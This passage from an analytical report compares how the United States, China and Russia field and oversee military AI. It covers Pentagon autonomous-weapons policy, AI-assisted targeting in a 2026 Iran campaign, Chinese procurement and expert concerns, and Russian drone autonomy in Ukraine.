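Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most new weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The services must also test them in realistic conditions. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews if the military need is urgent.

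The directive is a Pentagon policy, not a law, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive parts of it. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the directive. In June 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the Pentagon would soon update the policy, and that this could radically change how the United States uses AI in war. In July, Noah Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because people couldn't agree on what an autonomous weapon was. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

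Even a strict directive would leave a large gap because it governs weapons, and the AI that American forces have used most heavily in combat is a decision-support system, software that proposes targets, assessments or plans to a human commander. The special reviews for autonomous weapons don't apply because a person still approves the strike.

The Pentagon has also tried to stop AI companies from setting their own limits. Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted to keep the ability to restrict the use of its models for fully autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. By May 2026, the Pentagon had increased the number of advanced AI suppliers on its most classified networks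 from one to eight.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that private companies shouldn't make such policy decisions for the government, but they object that the Pentagon now favours suppliers with fewer restrictions while it can't independently check what they deliver. A company's restriction is a crude safeguard, since it doesn't establish whether a permitted use is safe. But removing it makes the Pentagon rely more on its own checks.

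### Maven in the Iran campaign

The 2026 war with Iran showed how quickly AI can increase the number of targets a military handles. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of Project Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Operations moved at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

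It is less clear how much of this was due to Claude. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) cites an intelligence official who gave a different breakdown. According to the official, older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The 5,000 figure seems to be a capacity rather than the number of targets struck on a normal day, since American forces hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

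A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each target can get more attention than that because many people work at once. If, hypothetically, 50 teams worked around the clock, they could spend 72 minutes on each target. At 5,000 targets a day, the same teams would have 14 minutes for each. American doctrine requires them to positively identify the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians and get a legal review. Whether they can do this properly depends on how many reviewers the military adds as the software gets faster, and it hasn't made that number public.

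In the latest public accuracy figures, from tests by an army corps in 2024, Maven correctly identified 60% of objects and human analysts identified 84%. The software has changed since then and may now be much better. The figures are for identifying objects in images, so they don't mean that 40% of strikes would hit the wrong target.

The time allowed for human review matters. Suppose software is right 60% of the time, and careful analysts catch 84% of its mistakes. About 64 of every 1,000 identifications would still be wrong. If hurried analysts using the same software caught only half of the mistakes, 200 would be wrong.

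The worst known case of civilian harm in the campaign is an American strike on an Iranian school that killed 156 people, including 120 children. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the evidence so far points to wider failures in American targeting, including outdated intelligence and unconnected databases, rather than to a discrete AI error.

That finding means the school is not a proven AI accident. AI may still have contributed indirectly, for example if the pace of targeting left people less time to notice that their information was old. Software that ranks targets faster will also pass on an old mistake faster if nobody has corrected the database. To find out, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what data it used and how long people spent checking it.

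Kane and Chaudhry say nobody inside or outside the programme knows how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were correct. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and the Pentagon may hold classified records that neither of them has seen. But without published figures, outsiders know that *N* has grown very quickly and can't estimate *p* for the most important military use of AI so far.

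### The officials' case for speed

American officials think that delay also puts people in danger. In November 2025, Hegseth said that his department wanted to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He meant that it should accept more failures when developing and buying weapons so that troops face less danger in battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a similar point about AI, saying that "speed defines victory" (GovCIO Media & Research, *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

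Ukraine provides some evidence for US officials who favor adopting military AI quickly. Steckler reports an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Senior Ukrainian officials at first resisted cheap drones flown by video link, and Russia gained an early advantage. An army that had waited for a perfect system would have lost soldiers and territory in the meantime. US officials also argue that having the best AI will deter enemies from attacking. Deterrence would be a real benefit, but it is almost impossible to measure.

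This argument is stronger when the country is at war. Suppose a new defence against drones would save ten soldiers a month. Three more months of tests would then lead to 30 deaths, so they would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than 30 deaths from faults. In peacetime, the same delay would cause no deaths directly, so the tests would be worthwhile if they prevented even one, leaving aside any effect on deterrence. Hegseth told officials to judge risks as if they were at war, which meant assuming wartime losses from delay even in peacetime. Within three months, the country was fighting Iran, which makes his instruction look less unreasonable than it would have in a long peace.

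The argument for faster fielding is also stronger for some systems than for others. If an interceptor fails, it endangers the same troops that faster fielding is meant to protect, so their commanders have good reason to weigh the risk of failure against the risk of delay. If a targeting system fails, much of the harm falls on foreign civilians, so rushing it may reduce the danger to American troops only by shifting some of that danger to other people.

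### Practice slower than policy

Steckler's study suggests that the Pentagon will find it hard to adopt AI as fast as its leaders want. He draws on interviews and his own experience as an army aviation officer to identify eight bottlenecks: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial weakness, testing requirements, the difficulty of integrating new systems, and oversight. He notes that the army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

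Several deadlines have already passed:

| Commitment | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several thousand autonomous drones under the Replicator programme | August 2025 | Hundreds delivered |
| First demonstrations of Hegseth's priority AI projects | July 2026 | Missed |
| A testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight subcommittee for AI, authorized by Congress | Before mid-August 2026 | None set up by then |
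| Report to Congress on how the cuts affected the independent testing office | 60 days after the 2026 spending law | Not submitted by May 2026 |

The Pentagon's slowness delays both weapons and the measures meant to make them safe. A mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, cited by Kane and Chaudhry, found that none could get security approval for software in less than six months, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-day rule. In July, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technology quickly, and suggested that requiring technologies to be mature could speed up delivery.

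Hegseth is trying to get around the delays. On September 30, he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, partly because the system for buying weapons wasn't keeping up with technology (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, officials were still setting deadlines to firm up the plan (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

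Slow adoption isn't always careful. Steckler describes the army's long attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. It soon became clear that the pairing didn't make units more effective, and some left their drones behind when they went to war. But the army rewarded people who reported success, and it continued the project for more than a decade. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the idea. The same incentives may also make it hard for the army to admit that an AI system is unsafe.

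Steckler also chose drones as his main example because they are among the hardest systems to adopt. Object-recognition software that fits on a small device performs about 30% worse than the laboratory version, and most drones in Ukraine still need a skilled pilot. Software that runs in a headquarters doesn't have these problems, which is probably why Maven spread while Replicator fell short. His evidence that practice lags behind policy is therefore strongest for autonomous weapons and weakest for targeting software, where American forces have already taken the most risk.

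Steckler recommends modernizing testing and oversight rather than eliminating them, because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust. This argument should appeal to officials who want speed, but soldiers may also trust a poorly tested system if its answers sound confident and usually seem right.

A major war would ease several of these bottlenecks. Steckler expects a war with a rival such as China to bring more money, faster reviews and much broader support for AI. The United States would then be using many of its new systems heavily for the first time, with a smaller testing office than it had in early 2025. The enemy might also mistake the systems' failures for deliberate attacks.

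## How China and Russia are adopting military AI

China and Russia have no equivalent of the auditors who publish reports on the Pentagon's AI, so outsiders have to work out what their militaries are doing from procurement notices, journals, speeches and wreckage in Ukraine. Six questions help compare them with the United States: how fast they field AI, how they test it, who can waive the tests, who oversees the work, what rules they set for human judgement over the use of force, and what has gone wrong. The evidence on China is mostly about what the military wants and what its experts worry about, while the evidence on Russia is mostly about what its drones do.

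### Contracts of three to six months

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

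The military wanted software to recognize ships and submarines, predict political unrest and help commanders plan. It also requested a system that could control more than 80 airborne craft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were aimed at American strengths, especially submarines and satellites, as one would expect from a challenger trying to offset an incumbent's lead.

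Most of the contracts were small, and many gave the supplier only three to six months to finish. One explanation is that the military was in a hurry. A military that orders thousands of projects at this pace may care more about having AI than about understanding it. A company with four months to deliver a target-recognition system has little time to test it in bad weather or against camouflage.

Probasco and colleagues think the military is mainly experimenting. The small sums suggest that it expects many projects to fail and wants to find out quickly which ones work. A prototype that fails in a laboratory kills nobody, and a cheap project is easier to abandon after four months than an expensive one after ten years. The US Army's long attachment to pairing helicopters with drones shows how hard it can be to give up a big project.

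Experimentation seems to explain the contracts better, partly because none was for a major weapon. But the danger they create depends on what the military does with the prototypes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it buys 1,000 prototypes, 200 of them seriously faulty, and puts every one that passes its tests into service. If the tests catch 90% of the faulty ones, 20 of the 820 systems in service will be faulty, or about 2%. If the tests catch only half, 100 of 900 will be, or 11%. The contracts would look the same in either case, and Probasco and colleagues have no information on which systems the military adopted or how well they performed.

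Some requests did set demanding standards, including one that required cameras with an error rate below one in 10 million. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 million trials without a mistake. A supplier might manage this with stored images, but hardly with real people walking past a gate. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which is a crude check on the supplier but doesn't test the product.

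These deadlines can't show whether China is faster than the United States. The Pentagon's 30-day rule applies to deploying an existing commercial model, while the Chinese deadlines are for delivering a project that might never enter service.

The Chinese military has also sought servers to run the Chinese commercial models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, according to procurement records found by two committees of the US House of Representatives (ChinaTechNews.com, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns*, 2026). The committees' chairmen want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI, and a request for servers doesn't prove that any commander uses the models.

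There is much less evidence of AI in Chinese combat units. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals in which Chinese military researchers publish. It found many reports of units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies, but only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of drones. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at a military university were testing software that lets one person control more than 200 drones. The demonstration was impressive, but the drones faced no jamming or enemy fire.

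### What Chinese experts say about testing

Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that Chinese strategists have many doubts about military AI. He read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using the technology. Affiliates of the Chinese military wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 had no listed affiliation or came from elsewhere.

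The experts worried that commanders couldn't understand, predict or reliably control AI systems. They warned that untrustworthy systems might kill civilians, attack friendly forces or escalate a conflict. Some thought AI wasn't safe for nuclear warning or command because it was too hard to explain.

They were also unhappy with how China tests military AI. Testing had no agreed standards, trials were expensive, and no military could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Some pointed out that testing each drone separately isn't enough, because a fault may appear only when the drones operate as a swarm. Danzig made much the same argument about American systems.

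Unlike the United States, China has little combat data for training or testing AI, because it hasn't fought a war since 1979. Some authors thought Chinese exercises were too unlike real fighting to make up for this. Experts at one naval academy complained that some military data existed only on paper.

China's military uses AI war games and predictive models to try to make up for its lack of combat experience, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025). These simulations could help officers practise, but a military that hasn't fought recently is poorly placed to notice when a simulation is unrealistic. Defense One (2025) raises similar doubts about how one Chinese planning system would perform in a real battle.

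Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so his sample can't show how common these worries are. His search terms may also have made concern about escalation look more common than it was. Six of his seven keyword pairs combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, and almost anyone writing about those subjects would mention the danger of war.

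This may explain why RAND found something different. Writers in its sample worried about scarce data, officers who didn't understand AI, hacking, and software that makes things up, but Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or losing control of AI. Many of the 16 journals they sampled are technical, and an engineer writing about radar has no particular reason to discuss how wars start. Wang and colleagues also suggest that researchers may confine such discussions to classified journals or leave them to civilians.

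The difference in dates could also matter, since Chinese researchers may have grown less worried about escalation after 2022. The two studies sampled such different writing that comparing them can't show whether this happened.

### Whether the caution reaches anyone in charge

Bresnick does not claim that the experts he read have any influence. Some of their complaints persisted into 2024 and 2025, when authors were still describing a shortage of realistic data but also proposing remedies, such as training courses for officers and artificial data to supplement real data. One article in RAND's sample proposed a platform for sharing equipment test data more widely. Researchers are evidently working on the problems, but that doesn't show whether a general would delay a system because of them.

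Most of the experts Bresnick studied thought China was behind the United States in military AI, and that belief could weaken their warnings. Probasco and colleagues cite China's short contracts as a reason for the Pentagon to buy faster. Officials in both countries can therefore find expert support for the idea that they need to hurry, as Scharre feared.

The Chinese military publicly insists that people must stay in command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the military's official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. Articles explicitly giving a human commander the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so their share of AI coverage grew only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. These keyword counts reflect what the military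 is willing to say, because the newspaper prints nothing without official approval, and the military might behave differently in a war.

Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that researchers at a military college built a virtual commander for simulated wars but confined it to the laboratory, because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. However, Iida (2022) found in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* that Chinese military writers expected AI and human officers to routinely share command decisions.

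### Leaders who distrust their officers

Probasco and colleagues write that China's military sees AI decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, whose judgement it doesn't trust. This gives China's leaders an unusual reason to want AI close to command. It is also the first real evidence in this report for Horowitz's suggestion that autocrats' distrust of their own people might lead them to embrace AI. The support is only partial, because he was mainly thinking of disloyal officers rather than incompetent ones.

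President Xi Jinping seems to worry about both. In January 2026, the government announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience. By August, only Xi and a career discipline inspector remained on the seven-member commission that runs the armed forces.

Lim thinks these purges could corrupt the AI that is meant to compensate for them. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that everything is going well. If planning software relies on his reports, it will learn from his exaggerations. Suppose a force claims that 90 of its 100 missile launchers are ready when only 60 are. Even software that made no errors of its own could use that figure to recommend an attack that needs 80, and leaders might start a war they would otherwise have avoided.

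The danger is smaller for systems that rely on cameras or sonar, because they don't depend on people to report data. Lim gives no example of a false report corrupting a Chinese AI system. But the military's leaders know about false reporting, because disciplinary rules issued in late 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Lim found no article in the newspaper linking such dishonesty to military AI. Its writers may not have noticed the connection or may not dare to mention it.

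Distrust could also weaken human control in practice, even though nothing in the procurement requests shows that China wants software to give orders. An officer who rejects the software's advice and turns out to be wrong may expect a harsher punishment than one who followed it, so he could formally have the final decision but almost never overrule the software.

### Chinese rules and oversight

The most recent statement about human control followed a meeting between President Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

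This agreement goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer. Bessent didn't define a "major" action, so the agreement might not cover a single drone that picks its own target. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets in a minute would still count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

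China also says it wants international rules. On December 6, the Chinese air force held a seminar on unmanned systems for representatives of more than 30 countries, where an official called for better coordination on rules (Xinhua's *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026)). The air force planned to display such systems at an air show starting the next day. The official's call may have been sincere, but it didn't commit China to anything.

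Because of secrecy, outsiders don't know who in the Chinese military can waive a test, or whether anyone independent of a project has to agree. The Communist Party supervises the armed forces closely, but its inspectors look for corruption and disloyalty, and there is no public sign that they check software. Even the evidence on procurement may become scarcer, because the requests that CSET studied are no longer online.

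There is no well-documented accident involving Chinese military AI. This is weak evidence of safety, because China has not used these systems in a war and could probably keep a peacetime accident secret.

### Russian autonomy in Ukraine

Russia can't hide its weapons so easily, because many of them crash in Ukraine. Wang and colleagues point out that most drones in the war still need a human pilot and don't coordinate with each other. Autonomy mainly helps at the end of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot selects a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

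Some Russian drones appear to go further. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a commercial Nvidia computer module and could navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. This account comes from Russia's enemy, and although wreckage can show what computer a drone carried, it can't show how often Russian forces let the drone choose targets or how often it chose wrongly.

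Russia's best-documented failure with an advanced drone came on October 5, 2024, when a Russian fighter shot down one of the country's own S-70 Okhotniks over Ukrainian-held territory. The Okhotnik is a large, stealthy combat drone, and Russia had built only a few. Its operators had probably lost control of it and wanted to stop Ukraine from capturing it intact. Russia hasn't explained what went wrong, so software may not have been the cause.

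Two other incidents show how dangerous similar failures could be, although they involved older kinds of automation or perhaps none. In December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack, and 38 people died when it crashed in Kazakhstan. In October 2025, President Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft. As in Tehran in 2020, a nervous military had let civilian aircraft keep flying near air defences that were on alert.

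In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied meaning to attack Poland, but Polish leaders thought the incursion was deliberate. A drone knocked off course by jamming can look much like one sent to test a rival's defences. NATO responded only with consultations and stronger air defences, but the chance of a forceful response (*q* in the earlier formula) would presumably have been higher if the drones had killed people.

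Little is known about how Russia tests its military AI. Manufacturers and front-line units change their drones quickly as jamming improves, so much of the testing probably happens in combat. Combat can show whether a drone reaches its target, but it may be that nobody checks whether the target was a civilian's car. Russian law punishes people for discrediting the armed forces, which discourages journalists and soldiers from exposing such mistakes.

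Russia has also resisted new international rules. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and Russia was one of three that voted against it. Russian diplomats argue that the existing laws of war are enough. Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the launch decision for the president, but it is unclear whether Russian forces have to get approval before a conventional drone selects a target.

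### What Ukraine suggests about war and rank

Ukraine and Russia have adopted similar drones, put similar guidance software on them and changed the designs every few weeks. Yet Ukraine is a democracy, is much weaker than Russia, and is neither an incumbent nor a challenger in the sense used here. This suggests that neither a country's military rank nor its type of government largely determines how it adopts autonomy.

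Jamming was stopping most of both armies' drones, and people were dying every month that the problem went unsolved. Senior Ukrainian officials hadn't welcomed cheap drones even though Ukraine was the weaker side, but experience in battle seems to have changed their minds.

Using more autonomy isn't necessarily reckless, because an army may then need fewer drones. At the midpoints of the Ukrainian estimate that Steckler reports, an army needs about 667 drones to reach 100 targets without AI-assisted navigation, and about 133 with it. If, to use invented numbers, each piloted drone had a 1% chance of hitting the wrong thing and the software doubled that to 2%, the army would make about three mistakes instead of seven. But if it still launched all 667 drones, as an army short of other weapons might, it would make about 13.

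War doesn't always push armies towards autonomy. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. Both armies have used whatever worked, and this method happened to preserve human control.

The comparison between Russia and Ukraine has limits. Ukraine fights mostly on its own land, so its mistakes are more likely to kill its own citizens, which gives it a reason to be careful that Russia lacks. The armies also copy each other's equipment, so they may be similar partly because of imitation. Neither publishes error rates, so they could be equally fast but differ greatly in how often they hit civilians.

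American experience offers some support for the idea that being at war affects how much risk a country takes more than whether it is an incumbent or a challenger. The United States greatly increased its use of AI targeting when it attacked Iran, while China, at peace, seems mostly to be experimenting. But Hegseth had already told American officials to accept more risk before the Iran campaign began, which suggests that leaders who expect a war, or fear losing a race, may take some of the same risks in peacetime.

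### The three powers compared

In the table, "known" means that documents or events directly support an entry, though sometimes only one side has described them. "Inferred" means the evidence is indirect, and "unknown" means there is too little public evidence to judge. The American column contains more criticism partly because American auditors publish their findings.

| Question | United States | China | Russia |
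|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of fielding | Fast for targeting software, slow for drones (known) | Fast prototyping (known); use in combat units (unknown) | Fast changes to drones in Ukraine (known); other systems (unknown) |
| Testing | Fewer independent testers, uneven monitoring (known) | Weak standards in 2020–2022, according to Chinese experts (inferred); current practice (unknown) | Mostly in combat (inferred) |
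| Waivers | A board can waive requirements not set by statute (known) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Oversight | Public audits, but too few staff (known) | Party supervision (known); any checks on AI safety (unknown) | Little independent scrutiny (inferred) |
| Human judgement over force | "Appropriate" judgement required, but not approval of every attack (known) | Commanders have the final say in official writing (known); detailed rules (unknown) | President decides on nuclear use (known); rules for drones (unknown) |
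| Known failures | No proven AI accident in the Iran campaign (known); error rate (unknown) | None well documented; true number (unknown) | Shot down its own Okhotnik (known), probably after losing control (inferred); error rate (unknown) |
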